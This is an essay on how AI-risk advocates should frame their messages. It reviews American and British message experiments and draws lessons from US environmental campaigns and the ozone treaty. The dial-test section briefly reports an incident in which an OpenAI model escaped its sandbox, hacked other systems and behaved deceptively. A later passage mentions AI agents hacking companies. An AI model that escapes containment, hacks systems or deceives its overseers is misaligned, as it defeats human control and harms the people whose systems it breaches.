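Leicht assumed in a 2025 essay that safety advocates could choose whether to have a movement. His critic objected the following spring that an anti-AI movement was happening "whether he likes it or not" and that advocates should try to steer it. By then, jasmi.news reported, AI was gaining salience faster than any other issue. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicted that AI would be the most important issue of the 2028 election, while noting that it didn't yet appear on Gallup's list of the country's most important problems. In September, Coxon's post passed 115 million views within days. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from that year in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

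Leicht's predictions have changed more than his advice. Replying to his critic, he strongly agreed that the movement would come either way, but still opposed attaching extinction risk to it. He thought campaigners could have enough power to discredit their own cause but not enough to get details such as an international treaty into law. In the ChinaTalk interview, he added that safety policy might not need public pressure, because the hacking abilities of new models had already alarmed senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He still opposed an indefinite pause but accepted that a modest, coordinated slowdown could be good policy.

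In that interview, which he gave before Coxon's warning, he doubted that catastrophic risk would become a major political issue, because he couldn't see what would alarm the public short of a catastrophe. That reasoning looks doubtful given that in September most Americans polled were concerned about human survival, though no catastrophe had happened. His prediction that public alarm wouldn't produce careful policy was more accurate, at least at first. The administration rejected calls for a slowdown that month, and Hendrix quotes Trump's response: "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that."

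## Which messages move people: the experiments

The advice to lead with everyday harms rests largely on two message tests, one American and one British, and messages about extinction came last in both. Other researchers have measured whether messages about AI change people's worry, their estimates of the risk or their support for regulation. Warnings of catastrophe did well in some of those tests. Hardly any two teams measured the same thing, so it matters what each one asked people to do.

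### An American test of eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues report that the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Using a method called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), the survey showed each participant 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling on each screen.

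Together the participants saw 15,945 screens, so each of the eighteen messages appeared about 3,540 times. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. The picks in this table are invented.

| Message | Times shown | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
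|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,540 | 1,300 | 592 | +0.20 |
| B | 3,540 | 885 | 885 | 0 |
| C | 3,540 | 700 | 1,231 | −0.15 |

A message that everyone picked as best whenever it appeared would score 1, and one that everyone picked as worst would score −1.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

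These scores compare the messages with one another, but don't show whether any of them worked. People pick one best and one worst message on every screen, so the eighteen scores would average about zero whether all of the messages would persuade people to sign a petition or none would. The scores also don't measure how strong each preference is. A message that everyone found very slightly less compelling than the other seventeen would score −1.

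Participants were also judging which messages would make them act, and people are often wrong about that. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said gentle climate messages would motivate them, but a test on 350,000 people found the opposite.

With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can noticeably lower the theme's average. One of the mental health messages described an AI that had been a "good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real. People disliked it so much that the theme averaged well below zero, although the other two messages averaged about zero. The existential risk theme could have a similar problem, since three messages are a small sample of the ways to describe extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few messages, but conclude that the theme matters more than the wording.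 That seems right for children, where all three messages did about equally well, but less so for mental health.

Weapons of mass destruction are also a catastrophic risk, since one made with AI's help could kill millions, but this theme did better than the present-day harms of inequality and mental health. That complicates the case for emphasizing everyday harms. Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about global security may have raised the theme's scores. It appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, two groups that safety advocates might not expect to reach with a warning about catastrophe.

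### A British trial of willingness to act

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, came closer to measuring action. In a preregistered trial published in March 2026, it had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act on them. Of the eleven harms tested, environmental damage came first with an index score of 100, while job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

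The index shows how the harms compare, but not how much reading about any of them changed people. The top harm, environmental damage, scored exactly 100, so the lab probably scaled the others to it. Suppose that 0 means no effect, and that reading about environmental damage made people half a point more willing to act on a seven-point scale. Extinction's score of 14 would then mean an increase of 0.07 points. The index would look the same if the increases were only 0.1 and 0.014 points, but the choice between the two harms would then hardly matter to a campaigner.

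The middle of the ranking is probably less reliable than the ends. If each participant read about one harm, the eleven groups had about 315 people each. When about a quarter of people sign a petition, two groups of that size can easily differ by 7 percentage points by chance.

By the end of the study, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing takes at least a little effort, so the trial is better evidence about mobilisation than the American test. But the figure covers all the participants together, so it shows only that many people will sign after reading about AI harms. It doesn't show that messages about environmental damage produced more signatures than messages about extinction. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects look for donors, the lab also warned that messages that work in an experiment might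 not work in a real campaign.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people would act; anxiety, fear and fatalism did not. People were also more willing to act on harms that seemed close in time and on harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. This could explain why messages about extinction did badly, since extinction tends to cause dread, and why messages about a data centre raising a town's electricity bills do well, since people can be angry with the company.

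But the lab didn't randomly assign people to feel angry or anxious. People who already distrust technology companies may be both angrier about AI and more willing to sign, so making other readers angry might achieve less than the correlation suggests. What people are angry about also changes with the news. During the week when people were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to make fake nude images of real people, anger about children's safety rose sharply in the trial's open-ended answers.

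Some of the lab's results are more encouraging for people who want to talk about catastrophe. Participants who read about AI-enabled warfare became more concerned about extinction than those who read about extinction. Transformer likewise reported that in the lab's research, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. This doesn't contradict the low score for extinction, because seeing a threat is different from being willing to act on it. Readers can perhaps easily imagine how an armed drone kills people, while someone writing about extinction first has to explain why an AI system would harm anyone.

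The American and British tests also covered different harms. Seismic's six themes didn't include the environment, and Social Change Lab didn't test harm to children from AI companions. Each left out a harm that did very well in the other test, or probably would have. An online experiment by Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, and his co-authors supports the environmental result. Negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. These messages had similar effects whether they came from a scientist or a journalist.

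Both tests included job loss, but the results are harder to reconcile, since it came first in the American test and scored a middling 58 in the British one. Americans may be readier than Britons to act on it, but the tests also asked different questions. The Americans chose between messages, while the Britons said what they would do, and there is separate evidence that messages about jobs change opinions more than behaviour.

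### Why support doesn't become signatures

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested messages about jobs on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, or none, assigned at random. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and higher productivity and promised to promote the technology. The balanced one said the future was uncertain and promised both to protect workers and to promote the technology.

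Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how each statement changed that share and the share who mentioned job losses when explaining their view.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |

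The pessimistic statement therefore persuaded people that the government should act on AI, but it didn't make them more willing to sign a petition themselves. The other two statements made them about 3 points less willing to sign.

Even people's stated willingness to act poorly predicted what they did. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% signed one on Change.org. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

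The difference from Social Change Lab, where more than a quarter signed, probably has a lot to do with how much effort signing took. Battiston and colleagues' participants had to follow a link at the end of the survey to another website and sign in public. A campaigner who gets a stranger to agree that AI threatens jobs has a similar problem, because the stranger still has to find the petition later.

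This experiment isn't a clean test of whether campaigners should lead with jobs. The statements covered industrial robots as well as AI. All the participants first answered questions about how both would affect employment, so even those who read no statement may have been thinking about jobs. Only about 340 people signed a petition, too few to compare the four groups reliably. Each statement also ended with a promise that the politician would act, which may have made a petition seem unnecessary, whereas a campaigner would ask people to sign because nobody had acted yet.

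Social Change Lab found a similar gap between willingness and action in a trial on protest rights. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five messages defending those rights on about 3,500 British adults. Three made people more willing to act than an unrelated text did, but only one, which described protests that had worked, changed what people did. It raised the share who clicked through to a real petition, or to a tool for contacting their MP, by 2 percentage points.

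If AI messages work the same way, a message that scores high on willingness to act may not produce any extra action. The protest trial also suggests that an example of success can be more effective than another reason to worry. This fits Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that frightening messages work better when people believe their actions will help. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly advises moving away from stories of inevitable harm.

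### From present harm to future risk

Most of these researchers tested one message at a time, but a speaker can use several in a row. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to find a sequence that works. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show which parts of a speech they like. Engagious ran the tests in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026.

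The August script had four parts.

| Part | What the speaker talked about |
|---|---|
| Current problems | Jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy |
| A real incident | An OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and behaved deceptively |
| Future problems | People using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself |
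| Specific rules | Government testing, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", export controls on chips, state safety laws and more say for citizens over data centres |

Engagious calls the second part the Hugging Face incident, after a platform where developers share AI models. In the July script, the speaker had instead argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did, which left conservatives unconvinced. The full extent of the incident became public between the two rounds, and Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of it. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they stopped treating the future risks as scaremongering.

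That is a plausible account, but Engagious changed at least two other things. In July the speaker had said that AI was "making people dumber", which did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it had made *them* dumber. In August the speaker said that AI was dehumanising, which scored much better. The August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Any of these changes could have helped, and no group heard the August script without the incident. A few forceful people can also change the mood of a focus group.

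Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that films make an AI takeover look like fantasy. But participants in the August groups, after hearing about a real model that escaped and hacked people, used the films to make sense of the story, not to dismiss it. This suggests that the films' effect depends on what people hear first.

Engagious didn't test the order of topics. Before the research began, its staff thought that a speaker should start with current concerns to gain credibility, then raise catastrophic risk, then turn to regulation. Both scripts followed that plan, so nobody heard the incident or the future risks first. The dial tests therefore show that an audience can accept a message about catastrophic risk when it comes after current concerns, but not that the audience would have rejected it at the start.

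The groups' reactions to the final part can help advocates choose what to ask for. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and disliked "more regulation", but were more open to specific measures. Liberals liked the measures too, though some thought companies would ignore them or the government would enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men feared that China would carry on even if the United States held back. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which campaigners for a global halt might not have expected.

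Engagious also tested a speech in favour of rapid AI progress, which participants found weak. They didn't believe its claims about miraculous gains in health and food production, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But AI companies would probably write a better speech, so this test doesn't show how the four-part script would do against real opposition.

### Stories and lectures about catastrophe

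Warnings about catastrophe did better when researchers measured worry or belief instead of action. In a study led by Tabi Ward for an honours thesis, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI before and after reading.

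Every story made people more concerned, but those about a single victim had a larger effect. Participants also rated those stories as more vivid, and in the team's analysis vividness explained the difference. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only one set in an imagined future, and the others came from news reports.

This weakens the technology founder's objection that extinction leaves nobody to root for. An advocate can describe what happens to one person in a catastrophe, as the makers of *The Day After* did for nuclear war. But the nerve agent story was about a weapon that a person might use, and an AI takeover may be harder to tell through one victim. People may also have called a story vivid because it worried them, so vividness may not have caused the worry. The team also measured how concerned people were, not whether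 they acted on it.

The Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the closest thing to a test of the plain extinction message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that participants' average estimate rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and that 61% of them didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the effect look larger than it was. Participants chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so a few people moving from one range to the next were enough to raise the median by 20 points.

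The effect also depended on how much people already knew.

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The large changes among newcomers are encouraging for advocates who speak plainly, because most voters are newcomers too. But 93% of participants already agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Participants also heard about an hour of argument. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, answered objections from the moderator, Greg Kestin, for 35, and took audience questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study. Some participants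 may have raised their estimates out of politeness, though the survey was anonymous.

A shorter presentation may be enough to worry people, at least briefly. In the pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% of them said they had become more concerned. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than ratings taken before and after, because people who have just read something alarming can easily guess which answer the researcher wants.

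Averages like these can hide large differences between listeners. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) used a survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups to identify at least six ways of thinking about AI, each with its own hopes and red lines. For the web version, Diffusion's *UK Compass*, people also reacted in real time to five policy messages. In the American MaxDiff test, messages about inequality did best with people aged 25 to 34, while people over 65 responded most strongly to those about children and jobs. Advocates can probably do better by choosing messages to suit their audience than by always using the one with the highest average score.

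### What the results imply about order

The six main tests answer different questions, so their rankings can't simply be added together.

| Test | What researchers measured | Did they compare messages at random? | How catastrophic risk did |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxDiff, United States | Which message people found more compelling | Yes | Extinction last, mass-destruction weapons moderately well |
| Trial of eleven harms, Britain | Willingness to act, plus a petition | Yes | Extinction last, but reading about warfare raised fear of it |
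| Political statements, three countries | Support for intervention, plus a petition | Yes | Not tested |
| Dial tests, United States | Reactions during a speech | No | More plausible after a real incident |
| Victim stories, three countries | Concern | Yes | AI-designed nerve agent the most compelling story |
| Harvard event | Estimated risk | No | Average estimate up 6 points |

None of these teams randomly varied the order of a speech, so the evidence for starting with present-day harms and moving on to catastrophe is indirect. The MaxDiff test suggests that everyday harms get people's attention, the dial tests suggest that a real incident makes future risks believable, and the protest trial suggests that people act when they hear that action works. Each inference is reasonable, but the tests used different people, countries and measures. An audience that likes the opening might still lose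 interest when the speaker turns to superintelligence.

Mentioning catastrophe at some point does seem safe. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction didn't make people less worried about immediate harms, and participants in the August dial tests accepted the future risks without turning against the proposed rules. An advocate who opens with jobs or children therefore has little reason to omit catastrophe unless time runs out.

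The evidence for opening with jobs is weaker than the MaxDiff result suggests. Jobs came first when Americans compared messages, but did only moderately well in the British trial, and the pessimistic statement about jobs didn't make people more willing to sign a petition. Environmental damage has better experimental support, though the evidence on willingness to act comes only from Britain. Messages about harm to children did consistently well in the MaxDiff test, but none of these trials measured whether hearing them makes people act.

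The tests also suggest that advocates should perhaps distinguish between concrete and abstract dangers, rather than between present and future ones. The catastrophic messages that did well were about weapons, warfare and a model that had already escaped, and people can imagine how each of those would hurt someone. Messages about extinction in general, which came last twice, don't explain how it would happen. But Seismic's themes differed in many other ways too, and only a trial that described the same catastrophe both concretely and abstractly could show whether concreteness made the difference.

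If that explanation is right, advocates who fear catastrophe could open with something other than jobs or extinction, such as AI that helps someone make a nerve agent or breaks into other people's computers. People who join because of either danger have a reason to support safety tests for the most powerful models, whereas people who join to protect their jobs may be satisfied with a retraining fund. This opening would also be easier to defend as honest, because it describes part of what the advocates fear.

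All the tests in the table took place before the warnings of September 2026. Messages about extinction did badly with Americans in October 2025 and with Britons by March 2026, when few people had heard company insiders say that AI might kill everyone. Most participants in the August dial tests were hearing about an escaped AI model for the first time. Many listeners have since read about AI agents hacking companies, so speakers may need to prepare them less before mentioning catastrophe, and the choice of opening may matter less.

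## What local and global environmental campaigns show

Message tests measure how people respond within minutes, so they can't show what happens to a movement that uses the same message for decades. The history of the American environmental movement provides some evidence. Congress passed most of the country's major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s, when campaigners mainly fought local pollution. It has passed far fewer since climate change became their main cause.

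### Smog, a burning river and buried chemicals

On 26 July 1943, smoke and fumes cut visibility in downtown Los Angeles to three blocks and stung people's eyes. City officials blamed a plant that made an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Public pressure closed it for a while, but the smog continued. According to *The Southland's War on Smog* (1997), a history by the region's air pollution agency, South Coast AQMD, California's legislature passed a law in 1947 that let counties set up agencies to control air pollution. The vote was 73 to 1 in one chamber and 20 to 0 in the other, despite opposition from oil companies and the Chamber of Commerce.

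At that point nobody knew what the smog was. In 1952 the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit announced that sunlight was turning fumes from refineries and cars into ozone, an irritating gas. Many residents still resisted a ban on backyard rubbish incinerators because they thought officials should deal with the refineries first. According to Distillations, officials had to run a publicity campaign to persuade people that invisible gases were to blame. California didn't require catalytic converters, which did the most to clean up cars, until the 1975 model year. LAist reports that the Los Angeles area exceeded the federal ozone standard on 234 days in 1978 and 115 days in 2023.

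This history supports part of the case for leading with everyday harms. Anger about smoke led to an agency that later dealt with gases people couldn't see. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots will similarly lead to a regulator that can deal with more dangerous models. But the public first went after the wrong target, and the main remedy took 32 years. Advocates who expect superintelligence within a few years can't count on having that long to correct mistakes.

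The 1969 fire on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, Ohio, is a standard example of a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that forces an issue onto the political agenda. On 22 June an oil slick on the river burned for less than half an hour and damaged two railway bridges. *Perceptions of the Burning River* (Stradling and Stradling, 2008) notes that the river had caught fire at least nine times before and that Cleveland's newspapers were mainly interested in the bridges. The fire became famous after *Time* wrote about it that August, using a dramatic photograph of a different fire, in 1952.

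Stradling and Stradling argue that people came to see the burning river as a worse problem because fewer of them made their living from the factories beside it. If so, distance from the problem made people less tolerant of it. Something similar may be true of AI, since the people who use it most tend to worry about it least.

The fire probably had only a modest effect on the law. Congressional staff who wrote the Clean Water Act of 1972 told E&E News, in *Did a burning river really fuel landmark law's passage?*, that people exaggerate its influence. Some members of Congress were already planning major changes, and National Geographic notes that an oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, had released three million gallons earlier in the year of the fire. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, gives Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 as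 examples of far larger disasters that achieved less. The Cuyahoga fire became a symbol for a movement that was already growing, which fits Social Change Lab's view that trigger events mostly strengthen existing movements.

Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, is a clearer case of a local campaign leading to a national law. A chemical company had buried about 20,000 tons of waste there and sold the land to the school board for a dollar in 1953. In 1978 chemicals were seeping into basements, and Lois Gibbs, whose ill son went to the school on the site, began knocking on neighbours' doors. The state moved the nearest families out that summer, and in 1980 President Jimmy Carter agreed to help hundreds more leave. That December Congress passed the Superfund law, which taxed chemical and oil companies to pay for cleaning up toxic sites across the country. Superfund mostly dealt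 with damage after it had happened, and that approach would be little help against an AI catastrophe. But the prospect of paying for a clean-up probably made companies more careful.

Both parties supported much of this legislation. President Richard Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. He later vetoed the Clean Water Act because of its cost, but Congress overrode the veto, 52 to 12 in the Senate and 247 to 23 in the House.

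### The turn to climate change

In the summer of 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had already begun. Climate change soon gave environmental groups a common cause, because people who wanted to save forests, conserve energy or clean the air could all offer ways to cut emissions. Senator Timothy Wirth, a Democrat, said that supporters of energy conservation should "ride the global warming issue", since saving energy would be right even if the theory was wrong. He wanted to use a global danger to win measures worth having anyway, which was the reverse of leading with everyday harms.

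The issue didn't divide the parties at first. The Reagan administration helped set up the United Nations' climate science panel, and in 1992 the Senate approved the first climate treaty without recording individual votes. AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* reports that in 1990 more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next 20 years, support fell sharply among Republicans and stayed about the same among Democrats.

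Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, has tried to explain this change. *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* (Heninger, 2024) questions the assumption that caring about the environment is naturally left-wing. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger argues that voters can't easily tell which side their national party would take on a local issue, such as a company's plan to dam a canyon, so a conservative hunter and a liberal teacher may both oppose the dam. National politicians have clear positions on a global issue, and voters tend to adopt their own side's position. Heninger concludes that the shift from local problems to climate change made it easier for one party to become the movement's permanent ally.

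Heninger doesn't think the shift made this inevitable, and says environmentalists failed to find allies among Republicans while some were still interested. Two badly designed proposals then made matters worse. The most important advice is to find allies in both parties.

The first was President Bill Clinton's 1993 tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It exempted solar and wind power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, which also produce hardly any carbon dioxide. Industries lobbied for exemptions, and each one granted encouraged other industries to ask for their own. Congress replaced the tax with a small increase in the tax on petrol. Some members who had supported the energy tax suffered in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, although gun control and a new Republican strategy also contributed.

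The second was the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions but not those of developing countries. That December, governments agreed to such a treaty. Clinton signed it but never asked the Senate to ratify it. Surveys before and after the public debate found that overall support for action hadn't changed, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans had moved away from it.

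Heninger also warns activists against taking on unrelated causes. An environmental group that takes positions on abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict will lose people who agree with it only about the environment. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* applies this to AI through an analogy. If an astronomer discovered an asteroid that may hit Earth, then kept tweeting about zoning reform, people would start to doubt that the asteroid was an emergency.

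This warning is awkward for advocates who want to lead with everyday harms. Heninger thinks local issues, such as data centres, make cross-party alliances easier. But an organisation that fears extinction and also campaigns on water, copyright and wages takes on new opponents with each cause. Heninger advises against becoming too committed to any local partnership. Heninger also thinks activists lose more trust when the public catches them being dishonest than when their message is honest but unpolished, which rules out using a local issue to disguise a fear of extinction.

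### Polluted water and global warming

Every March, Gallup asks Americans how much they worry about a list of environmental problems. Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low* (2026) reports that polluted drinking water came first, and that water pollution has been the top worry since 2001. The table shows the share who worried "a great deal" about each problem. The national figures are from UPI's *Gallup poll*. The party figures are from Gallup (2025), except those on data centres, which are from Gallup (2026).

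| Problem | All adults, 2026 | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution of drinking water | 56% | 44% | 63% | 19 points |
| Pollution of rivers, lakes and reservoirs | 50% | 35% | 63% | 28 points |
| Environmental impact of AI data centres | 46% | 27% | 56% | 29 points |
| Global warming or climate change | 44% | 8% | 70% | 62 points |
| Loss of tropical rain forests | 41% | 24% | 50% | 26 points |
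| Air pollution | 40% | 21% | 57% | 36 points |
| Extinction of plant and animal species | 37% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

The first and fourth rows fit Heninger's argument well, since the party gap on global warming is more than three times the gap on drinking water. Gallup also found that 63% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed an AI data centre in their area, a gap of only 12 points.

But rain forests are thousands of miles from most Americans, and they seem to divide the parties no more than rivers do. Air pollution, which people breathe at home, seems to divide them more. Each party group contained only a few hundred people, so a ten-point difference between the party gaps on two issues could be chance. Even so, distance can't be the main reason global warming divides Americans so much more than anything else on the list.

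The national ranking has also become closer over time.

| Year | Drinking water | Global warming | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 65% | 30% | 35 points |
| 2000 | 72% | 40% | 32 points |
| 2011 | 51% | 25% | 26 points |
| 2026 | 56% | 44% | 12 points |

Almost all of the recent rise in worry about climate change came from Democrats and independents. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that the share of Democrats who worried a great deal averaged 49% between 2009 and 2016 and has averaged 69% since. Among Republicans, the average fell from 15% to 11%, with a low of 6% in 2026.

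High average support nationwide hasn't protected climate policy. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that in a March Pew survey, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more climate policy. It also notes that the second Trump administration quickly reversed earlier measures. Some campaigners now talk about water instead. Climate Power's *Pollution Public Health Memo* (2026) advises them to describe environmental rules by their effects on households, such as healthcare costs and threats to drinking water.

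### Other explanations for the split

*A review of why did environmentalism become partisan* argues that Heninger provides little evidence about what environmental groups did in the early 1990s. President Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were responsible for the energy tax and the Kyoto treaty, and it isn't clear that activists could have stopped them or found a Republican equivalent of Gore. The review also notes Heninger's concession that nobody knows how far environmental groups had taken up social justice when the partisan split began. If they took it up later, their support for unrelated causes may have widened the split but can't have started it.

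The review suggests that the fight was inevitable, because in the 1990s politicians began proposing policies that would seriously reduce fossil fuel companies' profits. In 1989, oil, coal and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations. Conservative think tanks published papers casting doubt on climate science, a few a year at first and many more from 1996. This opposition probably matters a lot, but it can't be the whole explanation. Oil companies also opposed the 1947 smog law, which passed almost unanimously, and the parties continued to move apart after the coalition disbanded in 2001.

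Some people surely changed parties rather than their minds about the environment, but this sorting can't explain the whole gap between the parties, because it leaves overall support unchanged. Suppose there are 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, and 70 in each party want more environmental spending. If 20 of the Republicans who want it swap places with 20 Democrats who don't, support becomes 50% among Republicans and 90% among Democrats, but the total is still 140. In fact, Democrats' support stayed about the same while Republicans' fell, so overall support declined. Many Republicans must also have changed their minds, or younger ones must have started out with different views.

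The burden a remedy would place on Americans probably explains more of the pattern than distance does. Saving a rain forest would burden most of them little, while reducing air pollution means restricting their power plants and cars, and stopping global warming means replacing much of the energy system. If the same is true of AI, the risk of a partisan split depends at least as much on what advocates demand as on which harm they mention. In the September 2026 Politico poll, Harris and Trump voters likewise differed more over a pause than over the danger.

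### A global treaty that both parties supported

The ozone layer is the best example of a global problem that didn't divide the parties. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the layer of ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and the government banned most of them in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production, and they later agreed to phase it out. The Senate ratified the protocol unanimously, with President Reagan's support.

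Ozone depletion was a global threat, but people could picture what it would do to their own skin. Advocates who fear an AI catastrophe might look for a personal harm that has the same cause as the catastrophe. Job loss doesn't fit well, because a retraining fund can help displaced workers without making AI any safer. The ozone campaign faced a similar risk that a remedy would address only the personal harm. In 1987 newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel favoured hats, sunglasses and sun cream over a treaty. People ridiculed the idea, partly because these measures wouldn't protect crops or animals.

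The case also supports stating a danger plainly before it arrives. Many Americans gave up spray cans because of a scientific forecast, years before anyone reported the ozone hole. They gave up very little, though, since pumps and roll-on deodorants worked about as well. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted controls for years but began to support international limits in 1986, when it had substitutes in development. We can't tell how much of the treaty's success was due to concern about skin cancer and how much to the low cost of replacing CFCs.

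### Victims close to home

Heninger describes the years before 1988 as a period of local campaigning, but many people living with the worst pollution felt that environmental groups had ignored them. In 1982 residents of Warren County, a poor and mostly Black county in North Carolina, tried to stop the state from dumping soil contaminated with toxic chemicals there. Police arrested more than 500 people, and the state built the landfill anyway. The protests helped start the environmental justice movement, which campaigns against the concentration of pollution in poor and non-white neighbourhoods.

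In 1990 more than 100 activists signed a letter accusing ten of the largest environmental organisations of employing few people of colour and of supporting policies that affected poor communities without consulting them. Hanna, Bender and the people who wrote to Rishi Sunak now make much the same complaint about AI safety groups. They say that well-funded organisations choose the priorities while people already suffering harm have no say.

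The large environmental groups eventually took up the cause of families living beside toxic landfills. To those families, the landfill was the most important environmental issue, though someone worried about mission creep might see it as a distraction that tied the groups more closely to the left. Whether a cause is "unrelated" therefore depends on who decides what the movement is for. The same is true of biased software and underpaid data workers in AI.

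Taking up environmental justice needn't be unpopular either. George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) found that 78% of registered voters wanted stronger enforcement of pollution limits in low-income communities and communities of color. But popularity didn't protect Clinton's 1994 order that federal agencies address environmental justice, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

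### Where AI fits

AI's present-day harms resemble local pollution in some ways. A proposed data centre is the closest match, because neighbours can see it, they know who is building it, and a council can refuse permission. Scams and job losses are just as real to their victims, but no council can stop them. A worker who loses a job may not know whether AI was the reason, just as people in Los Angeles once didn't know where the smog came from.

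The danger of losing control of AI has more in common with the global problems.

| | Los Angeles smog | Ozone layer | Climate change | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people notice it | Stinging eyes | Scientific measurements | Measurements, then heat and floods | Tests and incidents that experts interpret differently |
| Who can act | A county, then a state | A few chemical companies and their governments | Nearly every country | A few AI companies and governments |
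| Substitute for the harmful product | Cleaner cars and fuels | Other gases, pumps and roll-ons | Clean energy, expensive at first | None with all the same benefits |
| Time to the main remedy | 32 years from the first severe smog | 13 years from the first warning | Unfinished after 38 years | Perhaps only a few years available |

AI looks more like ozone depletion than climate change when it comes to who can act. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts the billions of sources of greenhouse gases with the handful of leading AI companies. Many people in those companies also admit the danger, which fossil fuel executives seldom did. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, written soon after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, adds that safety measures for AI should cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy supply.

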